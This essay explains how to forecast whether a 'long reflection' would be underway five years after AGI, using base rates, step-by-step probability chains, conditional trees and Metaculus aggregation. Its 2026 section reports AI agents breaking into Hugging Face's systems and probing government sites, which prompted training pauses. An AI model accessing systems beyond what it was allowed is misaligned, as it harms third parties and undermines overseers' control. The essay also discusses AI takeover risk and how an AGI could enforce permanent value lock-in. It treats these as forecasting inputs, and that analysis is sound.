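Under Laplace's rule, counting fifty failed upheavals instead of ten cuts the probability of success at the next one by more than a factor of four. If the forecaster starts at 1 in 200, the same change cuts it by only about a sixth, because someone who expected failure learns little from seeing it. A low starting probability therefore makes the choice of which upheavals to count less important, but the forecast then depends heavily on that starting probability, which the record of failures cannot supply. One way to test a candidate is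 to work out what it would have implied before the first upheaval. With one virtual success, a starting probability of 1/N implies an even chance of at least one success in the first N − 1 trials, so 1 in 50 implies an even chance within the first 49 upheavals.

Davidson also tried starting the count for AGI in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, this lowered his 2021 estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. He thought the drop was misleading, because far more happens in a modern year than in an ancient one. When he weighted each year by its economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 220 modern years. Weighting by population gave 168, and weighting by technological progress gave 139. These adjustments brought his estimate back up to around 3%.

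The same weights greatly raise the estimated probability of a long reflection. If each year from 5000 BC to 2026 counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives about 0.07% for the next five years. With the growth weights, there have been about 290 trials, 70 of them since 1956, and the probability is 5/296, or 1.7%. If growth ran ten times faster after AGI, the five years would count as 50 trials and the probability would be nearly 15%. That last step seems wrong to me because it applies the arithmetic beyond its purpose. Faster growth plausibly brings more inventions per year, but it could just as well leave people less time to deliberate.

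### Four sets of historical cases

There has never been a long reflection, but several kinds of past event have resembled one in some respect. The most useful thing to count is how many of those arrangements were still in place five years later, because the Metaculus question is about what is underway five years after AGI.

Moratoria on a technology resemble a long reflection in that both involve restraint. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions, so the general halt lasted about seven months. The US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in October 2014 and resumed it in December 2017. Bans on cloning human beings have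 lasted longer. Many countries adopted them after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has verifiably broken them.

Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to DNA that later generations can inherit, is the closest of these cases to a long reflection. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society that it was appropriate. The halt therefore depended partly on a discussion of values. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, ignored the halt and announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, but a Chinese court sent him to prison and the norm was still in place in 2020. If a moratorium can be violated once and still count as having held, two of the four lasted five years. All four covered a narrow area of research,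 and most were about safety. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are too recent to count.

Treaties that set territory aside come closer to MacAskill's original picture, in which people put off settling space while they reflect. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military activity and freezes the territorial claims that seven of them had made. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body. The United States and the Soviet Union supported both treaties, which are still in force.

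Two later treaties did worse. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the 1967 treaty, but neither superpower joined. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and took 12 years to come into force. Five years after negotiators agreed on the text, two of these four treaties were working and included the most capable countries. None of the four set up a process for deciding what the territory is ultimately for. Countries also gave up little at the time, because there was no profitable way to mine the Antarctic or settle the Moon. A ban on something that AI had just made cheap would be harder to maintain.

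The founding of a new international order after a great war resembles the start of a long reflection in its circumstances. Power has shifted suddenly, the old arrangements have failed, and leaders are already meeting to design new ones. The settlement of 1815 led to the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers held regular congresses. The settlement of 1919 led to the League of Nations, and that of 1945 to the United Nations. All three were still meeting five years later, but counting only these famous cases would overstate the success rate. The end of the Seven Years' War in 1763 and the end of the Cold War in 1991 also redistributed power, and neither produced a new body for keeping peace among the great powers. Including them lowers the success rate to three out of five.

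The founders of these orders wanted to prevent another war and to protect their own interests. They made lasting decisions quickly, including where to draw many of the world's borders. In 1946 the United States did propose putting atomic energy under international control, which would have restrained a transformative technology as it appeared. The Soviet Union never agreed to the plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

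Citizens' assemblies resemble a long reflection in that they deliberate. Their members, chosen largely by lottery, hear from experts, argue, and make recommendations. British Columbia held one on its voting system in 2004, and France held one on climate policy in 2019–20. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 recommended allowing abortion, and about two-thirds of voters then agreed in a referendum, which suggests that a small deliberating group can help to settle a moral question for a country. A Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world discussed climate change in 2021. All four finished within about two years. The German-speaking region of Belgium, which has around 80,000 inhabitants, created a permanent citizens' council in 2019 that was still running in 2024, so one of the five lasted. None of the five had the power to forbid anything.

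| Class | Cases | In place after five years | Long reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratoria on a technology | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Treaties that reserve a territory | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Settlements after great wars | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Citizens' assemblies | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If we leave out 1763 and 1991, when nobody founded anything, 16 arrangements remain, and eight of them lasted five years. Half is a reasonable first guess for the probability that a long reflection, once begun, would last five years. It is almost no help in estimating whether one would begin, because most of these lists include only occasions when people acted. They leave out the many technologies that nobody paused and the many territories that nobody reserved.

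### Evidence that comparison classes help

The best evidence for starting with a reference class comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, participants chose which questions to forecast from a list of 100 to 150, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a training course of no more than an hour, which covered reference classes and base rates along with averaging, updating on new evidence, and common biases. The trained participants had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

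The experiment tested the course as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the fourth year, the team asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in each explanation. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy. The researchers compared scores within each question, so the link does not just reflect people using comparison classes on easier questions. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and those who look up a base rate may be more careful in other ways. In the first year, a different course that taught people to work through scenarios and question their assumptions did as well as the probability training.

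Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, also found that a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew, in their case for private-equity investment decisions. This is a reason to be wary of relying on Asilomar alone, since it is only one of several moratoriums and people who work on AI policy tend to know it well.

It is less clear that the advantage carries over to a long reflection. The tournament questions usually resolved within months, and forecasters could count many past missile tests and elections. Some questions concerned events without close precedents, such as a country leaving the eurozone, but even then forecasters could look at other currency unions. They also received scores while they were still forecasting, so they could notice when they had chosen a misleading reference class. Forecasts about a long reflection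 won't be scored until the mid-2030s at the earliest. An improvement of about 10% in the Brier score is useful, but it came from people who could find a sensible reference class, and the choice of class for a long reflection can change the estimate by a factor of 80.

### Weighting several classes

Because the evidence was weak, Davidson used several classes that might be relevant. He worked out what each implied for the first-trial probability and gave more weight to those that resembled AGI more closely. His best data were on mathematical conjectures and implied a yearly chance of about 1 in 170, but he gave that class the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, although he had only 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years.

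A forecaster can adapt this to a long reflection by first choosing one version of the event and keeping to it. This example uses a version close to MacAskill's 2018 description, in which people worldwide put off irreversible acts while they work out what is valuable. Under the last section's looser criteria, which require only an advisory body, the settlements after great wars would support a much higher starting probability.

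Next, the forecaster should write down the classes before calculating any rates, to avoid dropping those that give unwelcome answers. Each trial should be an occasion when a long reflection could have begun. This rules out the treaties and the assemblies, which are better evidence of whether an arrangement lasts. The forecaster can use the moratoria by broadening the class to technologies that alarmed their developers. Adding nuclear weapons to the four earlier cases makes five.

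Each class then needs a first-trial probability. The table uses 1 in 50 for upheavals and for alarming technologies. It uses 1 in 20 for the settlements, because leaders at a peace conference have already gathered to plan the future. These probabilities and the weights are all guesses. Lovallo and colleagues also propose similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to past cases that more closely resemble the new one, and the weights here follow the same idea.

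| Class | Failures | Starting probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past upheavals | 10 | 1/60, or 1.7% | 40% |
| Settlements after great wars | 5 | 1/25, or 4.0% | 30% |
| Alarming technologies | 5 | 1/55, or 1.8% | 20% |
| Calendar years | 5,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives 2.2%. This is the right calculation if the weights represent how likely each class is to be the best guide. Nuclear weapons and the world wars each appear in more than one class, so the forecaster shouldn't become more confident just because several classes give similar answers.

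The last step is to test how much the estimate depends on the guesses. Using equal weights barely changes it, to 1.9%. Using Laplace's 1 in 2 for the first trial of the three event-based classes raises it to 10.5%, and dividing the table's first-trial probabilities for those classes by ten lowers it to about 0.3%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the first-trial probabilities rather than the weights.

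Converting the probabilities to odds shows how strong the evidence must be to move a forecaster from each starting point to the 5% on Metaculus. A forecaster who starts at 2.2% needs evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely in worlds heading for a long reflection as in other worlds, and one who starts at 0.3% needs evidence that is nearly 20 times as likely. A forecaster who starts at 10.5% needs evidence against a long reflection that is strong enough to cut the odds by more than half.

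## Estimating the steps that would lead to a long reflection

The 2.2% from the last section is based on what followed other upheavals. A forecaster can also list the steps needed for a long reflection to be underway five years after AGI, give each a probability, and multiply. The Metaculus series lets forecasters assume that AGI has arrived and that humanity has survived it. Five more conditions must then be met. People must keep control of their AI systems, and no faction can have locked in its own values. Events must be stable enough for people to deliberate. Enough of the major powers must want a reflection, and they must organise one that outsiders can recognise before the five years are up.

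Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The fourth probability, for example, is the chance that the major powers want a reflection in a world where people control AI, nobody has locked in their values, and events are fairly calm. If a forecaster follows this rule, multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability that all five steps happen. The long reflection being forecast here is again the version close to MacAskill's 2018 description.

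### Keeping control of AI systems

The case for optimism is that almost everyone wants to avoid losing control. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argues that the risk could be high only through a major failure of rationality, with the people building superintelligent AI either deluded about the danger or willing to gamble with their lives for a little more power. He estimates that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion, or about $3,000 each, to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. A frightening accident could lead people to act on some of that willingness.

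Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a major failure of rationality is normal for anything that requires foresight. He pointed out that ordinary people spend more time and money on their local sports team than on anti-ageing research, although ageing kills almost everyone who lives long enough.

MacAskill cites a Metaculus forecast of about 4% for human extinction and Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential catastrophes this century. If both are right, 96 of every 100 futures avoid extinction, and 12 of those 96, or one in eight, still end in some other existential catastrophe. Some of those catastrophes would not involve AI, and some would come long after the five-year mark, so the chance of losing control before then should be lower.

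Many specialists are more worried. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts for the Forecasting Research Institute, and 13 of them put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 above 10%. The researchers found them through personal recommendations and did not expect them to be representative. In an earlier and larger tournament, the median expert said 3%. A probability between 0.8 and 0.9 seems reasonable for this step.

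### Avoiding lock-in by one faction

Even if people keep control of AI, a few of them might use it to settle the future for everyone else. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this is technically possible. They define lock-in as an event before which many long-run outcomes are possible and after which only a much smaller set has any real chance. A society could therefore keep changing after a lock-in, as long as nobody powerful was likely to adopt values outside that smaller set.

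In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how AGI could make a constitution permanent. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to lock in its constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It makes sure all military and police AIs obey the constitution, watch for anyone building AIs that don't, and refer disputes to the original AGI. It keeps copies of that AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy it. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

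In the past, rulers died and their successors wanted different things. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers might also design the next generation to agree with them, which would leave little need for a police force.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book at the blog Crooked Timber, objects that the lock-in argument assumes too much cooperation. One of the argument's premises is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the permanent institution and give it the means to defend itself. The reviewer thought it utopian to expect the great powers to opt for world peace under the stress of climate change. This is a good objection to lock-in by agreement, but it is weaker against lock-in by conquest, or by one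 country that locks in its own values at home and gains power later. It also applies to a long reflection, which needs much the same agreement.

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, but a forecaster needs the chance of lock-in within five years. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, partly because of extinction and AI takeover, which leaves a good deal undecided in 2100. But he also expects AGI to speed up technology so much that many of the relevant inventions arrive within years or decades. A probability of 0.6 to 0.75 for avoiding lock-in in the first five years allows for a substantial risk of early lock-in while treating it as less likely than not.

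The same technology could help a long reflection. If two rivals could train their military AIs to uphold a treaty, and could inspect each other's systems, neither would have to rely on the other's good faith. MacAskill thinks some such treaties would appeal to both sides, and the treaties would not have to be permanent. A treaty that delayed space settlement by a century would suit a long reflection well.

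### Enough stability to deliberate

Ord's plan puts safety first and reflection second. Stocker argues in a 2020 essay, *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, that the two cannot be separated. Nuclear war is the best understood existential risk, and the danger comes mostly from politics. To remove it, the world might need a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But how to govern the world is the kind of question people would want the long reflection to answer. Stocker makes the same point about human enhancement, which MacAskill mentioned as something that might come before the reflection and improve it. Enhancing people first would mean deciding to change human nature before the reflection could consider whether to do so.

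Ord doubts that existential security requires a single world state, and he worries that such a state could lock in bad values. He guesses that security requires only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Those rules would be a commitment, but people could still choose among a very wide range of futures.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the reflection itself would require much more control than this. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. Cities came to depend on cars this way, and changing them back would now be enormously expensive. Within a few decades, such choices can add up to changes that society could reverse in principle but that would be too expensive to reverse in practice. To prevent such changes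 for centuries, governments would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely than they would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks coordination on that scale would amount to "world government".

A reader in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested that a reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Someone replied that perhaps only total extinction is irreversible if any amount of effort is acceptable. Banning every change that is hard to reverse would require something like Hanson's world government, while a ban only on extinction wouldn't disrupt ordinary life but would provide little pause. A workable reflection would have to ban a few specific large acts, such as sending self-copying probes to other stars, and let the rest of society keep changing.

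This step is harder because, if MacAskill is right about the speed of technology after AGI, the five years in the Metaculus question could be among the most turbulent in history. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, doubted that a long and careful reflection was the most likely outcome. He was more worried that the world would accidentally pass a point of no return before thoughtful people had any say.

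There are also reasons to expect calm. Advanced AI could help leaders foresee accidents and avoid mistakes, and most of human history was very static compared with the period since the industrial revolution. But too much calm might make the reflection worse. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, warns that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Stocker similarly worries that good philosophy may depend on the pressures of its own time. Thucydides, for example, wanted to write a work for all time, but he could not have written it without living through the Peloponnesian War. These two arguments are more about how good a reflection would be than whether one would be underway, so they should have little effect on the forecast. A range of 0.4 to 0.55 for stability gives more weight to the reasons to expect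 turbulence.

### Whether the major powers would want one

MacAskill originally argued that people who disagree about the best future could all support a period of reflection, because each can hope to be proved right. The delay would also be very short compared with the length of the future, so even a tiny improvement would justify it.

This reasoning works for someone who cares about the whole of the future, but governments and voters mostly care about the next few years or decades. A society could be heading for serious moral errors and not care. MacAskill acknowledges this problem in his 2025 summary, saying there is little underlying desire to make sure that people thousands of years from now have avoided some subtle but important moral mistake.

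Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, distinguishes between wanting something that happens to be good and wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. A person who wants to help the poor might still want to even if they learned that something else mattered more. Only someone with the second kind of motive has much reason to spend years finding out what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would reject the idea of open-ended moral reflection as confused, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their wiser future self alien. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after endless ethical reflection they would give the money to strangers, but few people would return the present for that reason.

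Better advice might not change this. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are wrong. They could use superintelligent advisers in the same way.

Greater wealth might help more. People tire of spending on themselves sooner than they tire of spending on causes, so a much richer society might devote more to its ideals. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, only about 6% of the $800 billion their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Even very rich people may want power or monuments more than they want to know what is right.

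Whether people would agree at the end of a long reflection also affects whether they would begin one. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people leave the same place in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If there are no objective moral truths, people have little reason to reach the same conclusions. If there are such truths, they may be so strange or demanding that people prefer not to learn them. A government that expects its values to be rejected has a good reason not to take part.

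If groups with different values can get nearly everything they want by trading, as MacAskill now hopes, their leaders might see no need to spend a century reflecting on values first. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that bargaining also invites threats, since one side can threaten to do something the other finds terrible unless it gets its way. That is a reason to agree on some rules before the bargaining starts, and groups could do that during a period of reflection.

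Some delays would require people to give up much more than others. A commenter on Hanson's essay thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then forbid any treatment that lets people live past 120, because the personal benefit would be too great. The commenter thought society could delay expensive technologies that do little for anyone's own interests. By this reasoning, leaving other star systems alone should be far easier than holding back medicine.

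Rivalry is another obstacle. Stocker argues that if the first group to explore the galaxy gains a large enough advantage, breaking an agreement to wait will be selfishly rational. Each side would know this about the other, so in Stocker's view trust would collapse and the chance of completing the reflection would fall to zero. A simple example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a country values getting to space first at 100, an agreement that everyone keeps at 60, and being left behind at 10. Without enforcement, a country that expects its rival to wait does better by racing. But suppose inspectors catch half of all violations in time, and a country they catch gets nothing. Breaking the agreement is then worth 50 on average. If q is the chance that the rival breaks the agreement without being caught in time, waiting is worth 60 − 50q, so waiting is better if q is below 20%.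 Trust could still collapse if the countries became suspicious enough, but with decent inspections it could also last.

### What happened in 2026

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September and planned to resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

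Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a broader slowdown. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. He had in mind an extra year or two, whereas Ord's long reflection would last for centuries.

Governments matter more than companies for this step, and their record is mixed. Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, 2026). A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The two countries could eventually use these talks to discuss long-term aims, but so far they have not agreed to limit AI development. Trump's term ends in January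 2029, so if AGI arrives around 2030, as the Metaculus community expects, his successors will make the key decisions.

A company's two-week pause to repair its safeguards is weak evidence that people would stop to reflect on their values. The companies paused because their systems had done things that nobody wanted, and people with very different moral views can agree that an AI shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Such a pause naturally ends when the engineers have fixed the problem. A long reflection would start at about that point, when the technology is safe and profitable and the only reason left to wait is that people might be wrong about what to do with it.

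By Bayes' rule, the update should be small. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 90% chance of safety pauses like these in worlds heading for a long reflection, and a 60% chance in other worlds. The pauses then multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises a starting probability of 2.2% to about 3.3%. If the president's position is only 0.7 times as likely in worlds heading for a long reflection as in other worlds, the probability falls back to 2.3%. Other forecasters would choose different numbers, but a large change in either direction is hard to justify.

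Some people think a disaster would change the politics. A commenter on Hanson's essay would not be surprised if misaligned AI caused a global catastrophe and the United States and China then agreed to a moratorium lasting decades, with serious research on ethics as well as safety. This seems the most plausible way for a safety pause to become a long reflection, but governments would have to keep waiting after the fear had faded. A range of 0.2 to 0.35 for this step may be too high, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the first three steps have gone well.

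### Organising it in time

Even if the major powers want a long reflection, they would have to agree on its rules, decide who takes part, and create something that a question resolver could identify, all within five years of AGI. The Convention on the Law of the Sea took more than ten years to come into force after negotiators had settled the text.

AI could make negotiation much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent delegates to search through enormous numbers of possible deals, and new kinds of contract to make broken promises less of a worry. People have also begun to work on the institutions. Forethought's list of papers for January 2026 includes *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* and *AGI and World Government*. Governments that wanted a convention quickly would have some drafts to start from.

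AI could also finish the reflection too quickly for it to count under the Metaculus question. Stocker draws on the simulation argument, the idea that future computers could recreate the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived. All human thought so far has taken around 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet might perform 10⁴² every second. Such a machine could in theory repeat all of that thought a million times a second, and might settle in days what MacAskill hoped people would settle in 10,000 years. Stocker doubts that this would save the idea of a long reflection, because people would first have to build the machine and could make irreversible mistakes before it was finished.

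If a reflection began early, it might be hard to stop. Hanson worries that people would grow used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker likewise asks why anyone would want to stop once humanity had managed to run a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years. Both mean this as a criticism, but the difficulty of stopping also makes a reflection that begins in the second year more likely to be underway in the fifth. The risk that a reflection would never end is also a reason for governments to refuse one, which belongs in the fourth step.

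Much of the argument over Hanson's essay is about whether a long reflection would be good, and forecasters can easily let that affect their estimates. Some readers preferred even a permanent reflection to the futures they feared most, while others thought any attempt to plan humanity's future on this scale would be dangerous. These opinions matter to the forecast only to the extent that people in power are likely to share them. The estimate of 0.3 to 0.45 for the fifth step reflects the short deadline and the need for visible evidence.

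### Multiplying the five steps

The table collects the lower and higher numbers.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Lower | Higher | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control of AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| No faction locks in its values | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Events are stable enough | 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Enough major powers want it | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| It is organised and recognisable in time | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
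| All five | 1.2% | 5.8% | 5.08 |

No single number changes by more than 0.15, but the higher product is five times the lower one. Someone who thought the lower answers slightly pessimistic at every step could easily arrive at the 5% that Metaculus showed in November 2025. The numbers are illustrative, so they do not confirm the community's forecast even though their range includes 5%.

The last column shows where more research would help most. Moving only the first step from its lower to its higher value raises the 1.2% estimate to 1.3%, while doing the same for only the fourth step raises it to 2.0%. Someone with a week to work on this forecast should probably use it to find out what governments want, even though far more people have written about whether humans will keep control of AI.

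### Mistakes in building the chain

The most serious mistake is to estimate each step separately and then multiply the probabilities as if the steps were unrelated. Many of the same conditions make all five steps more likely. For example, if governments trust each other, people are more likely to build AI carefully, avoid a takeover, stay calm, want a reflection and organise one quickly.

Suppose one possible world in five is cooperative and the other four are full of rivalry. The next table gives each step's chance in both kinds of world, along with the overall averages, which match the lower numbers above.

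| Step | Cooperative worlds (20%) | Rivalrous worlds (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| No lock-in | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Stability | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Powers want it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Organised in time | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All five | 29.7% | 0.24% | 6.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives 1.2%, but the true probability in this example is 6.1%. If the first four steps have happened, there is about a 90% chance that the world is one of the cooperative ones, so the fifth step has a 65% chance. A forecaster who wrote down 30% would have overlooked the evidence from the earlier steps. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by imagining each stage in some detail before moving to the next, and asking what kind of world would have got that far.

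Conditions that make one step more likely can also make another less likely. The Crooked Timber objection suggests that the powers most able to agree on a long reflection are also the most able to agree on a permanent settlement that suits them. And if governments would want a reflection only after a catastrophe, the fourth step is less likely in calm times.

The answer is also too low because the chain covers only one route to a long reflection. A dominant power might lock in a fair procedure for deliberation instead of its own values, or an AI system that had escaped human control might encourage people to reflect. With the lower numbers, there is a 32% chance that people keep control of AI and some faction then locks in its values. If 3% of those factions held a genuine long reflection, this would add about one percentage point and almost double the 1.2%. The resolution criteria would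 have to settle whether a reflection under a dictator should count.

A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people are reluctant to write 0.98 or 0.99 even for steps that are almost certain. Ten steps at 0.9 each give only 35%. One check is to combine several steps and estimate their joint probability directly. Suppose a forecaster considers a world that has kept control of AI and avoided lock-in, and gives 0.4 to stability, 0.2 to the powers wanting a reflection and 0.3 to organising it in time. Together, these estimates imply a 2.4% chance that all three happen. If that seems far too low, at least one of the three numbers is probably wrong.

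The opposite mistake is to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every case that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion made the whole story easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the breakdown.

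A long reflection that follows an AI disaster and a US–China moratorium can't be more likely than a long reflection that starts for any reason. This story can also seem more likely than it is, because it includes a reason for rivals to cooperate and each part seems to follow from the one before. If the disaster has a 20% chance of happening, a 30% chance of leading to a moratorium, and the moratorium has a 10% chance of turning from safety to values, the whole sequence has a 0.6% chance. It may still be one of the more likely routes, and a forecaster should add its probability to those of the other routes rather than use it as the total.

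### Conditional trees

Breaking an event into steps is more useful if a forecaster can learn early how some of them turn out. McCaslin and colleagues tested a way to find steps worth asking about. Their method uses a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how much one event would raise or lower the chance of a later one. In their example, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and exposure to the disease then multiplies it by 3.5.

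Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed 24 people: the 21 experts mentioned earlier and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given that something earlier in the tree had happened. The researchers offered $1,000 to those whose interviews led to the most valuable questions. They then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.

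Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each question and said how each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The researchers used these forecasts to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much the forecasters expected to learn from the answer. A question about an event that would greatly change their estimates still has a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

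A simple way to compare forecasting questions is to measure how far each should move the forecast of a long reflection on average. Suppose a forecaster gives a long reflection a 2% chance. A treaty to slow AI for safety has a 20% chance and would raise the forecast to 4%. Without a treaty, the forecast has to fall to 1.5%, so that the two possibilities still average 2%. The expected movement is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8 percentage points. Now suppose a government might promise to put off settling space until the public has discussed its values. This would raise the forecast to 30%, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, so the expected movement is under 0.6 points. The treaty is therefore the better question, even though the promise would raise the forecast much more if it happened.

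Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The superforecasters expected the answer to remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with about 0.3% for the best platform question. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

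These results show which answers eight people expected would change their minds. Nobody will know whether their minds change until the questions start to resolve in 2030. The superforecasters spent no more than a minute on some of the forecasts and were fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts had different preferences and put more weight on whether researchers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI.

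Nobody seems to have built a conditional tree for a long reflection. The fourth step would be a good place to start, because it has the widest range in the chain and governments will provide some evidence about it well before the end of the 2030s. One question might ask whether, by the end of 2029, the United States and China will have signed an agreement that limits some use of AI even after both consider it safe. Another might ask whether any government with a space programme will have made public consultation about long-term values a condition of settling other worlds. The interviews would probably produce better questions. McCaslin and colleagues found the full process expensive, and suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

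## How Metaculus and prediction markets produce a community forecast

Suppose someone works through the five steps, settles on 2%, and enters that forecast on the long-reflection question on Metaculus. Visitors to the page see only the community prediction, a single forecast that Metaculus computes from everyone's entries. How far her 2% moves it depends on how many other people have forecast, what they entered, and in what order.

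### Entering a forecast

Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster who got 0.1% by counting calendar years could enter that figure, but one who thought the chance was one in a million would have to overstate it by a factor of a thousand.

When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones. In this series the hidden period seems to have been short. The sister question on philosophical competence, by will_aldred, opened on 23 July 2024 and has a "spot scoring time" on the same day, which is normally when Metaculus reveals the community prediction. If the long-reflection question had the same settings, almost everyone who came after the first day could see the community prediction before entering a forecast. Users can hide it in their settings, but it is visible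 by default.

A forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it. Metaculus gives the example of a five-day question. Alex enters 80% and Bailey enters 60% on the first day, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar enters 20% on the second day, and the community prediction falls to 60%, the median of the three forecasts. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving only 80% and 20%, and the community prediction falls to 50%. The community predictions for the earlier days do not change.

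### How much weight each forecast gets

When a question has more than a few forecasters, Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. It keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers them from the oldest, 1, to the newest, N. Under the published formula, forecast number n has a weight proportional to e^√n. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus then sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest probability and adds their weights until it reaches half the total. The forecast at that point is the community prediction. Metaculus's website code is public, so anyone can check whether the formula has changed. The figures below assume that it hasn't, and that all 31 forecasts on the long-reflection question still stand.

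The oldest of the 31 forecasts has a weight of e¹, or about 2.7, and the newest has a weight of e^√31, or about 262. The weights total 2,526, of which the newest six contribute 1,262, or 49.97%.

| Forecasts, by age | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Oldest 15 | 12% |
| Next 10 | 38% |
| Newest 6 | 50% |

The seven newest forecasts carry 56% of the weight. If all seven were 5%, the community prediction would be 5% whatever the other 24 people predicted. A prediction listed as coming from "31 forecasters" may therefore reflect the opinion of a much smaller group.

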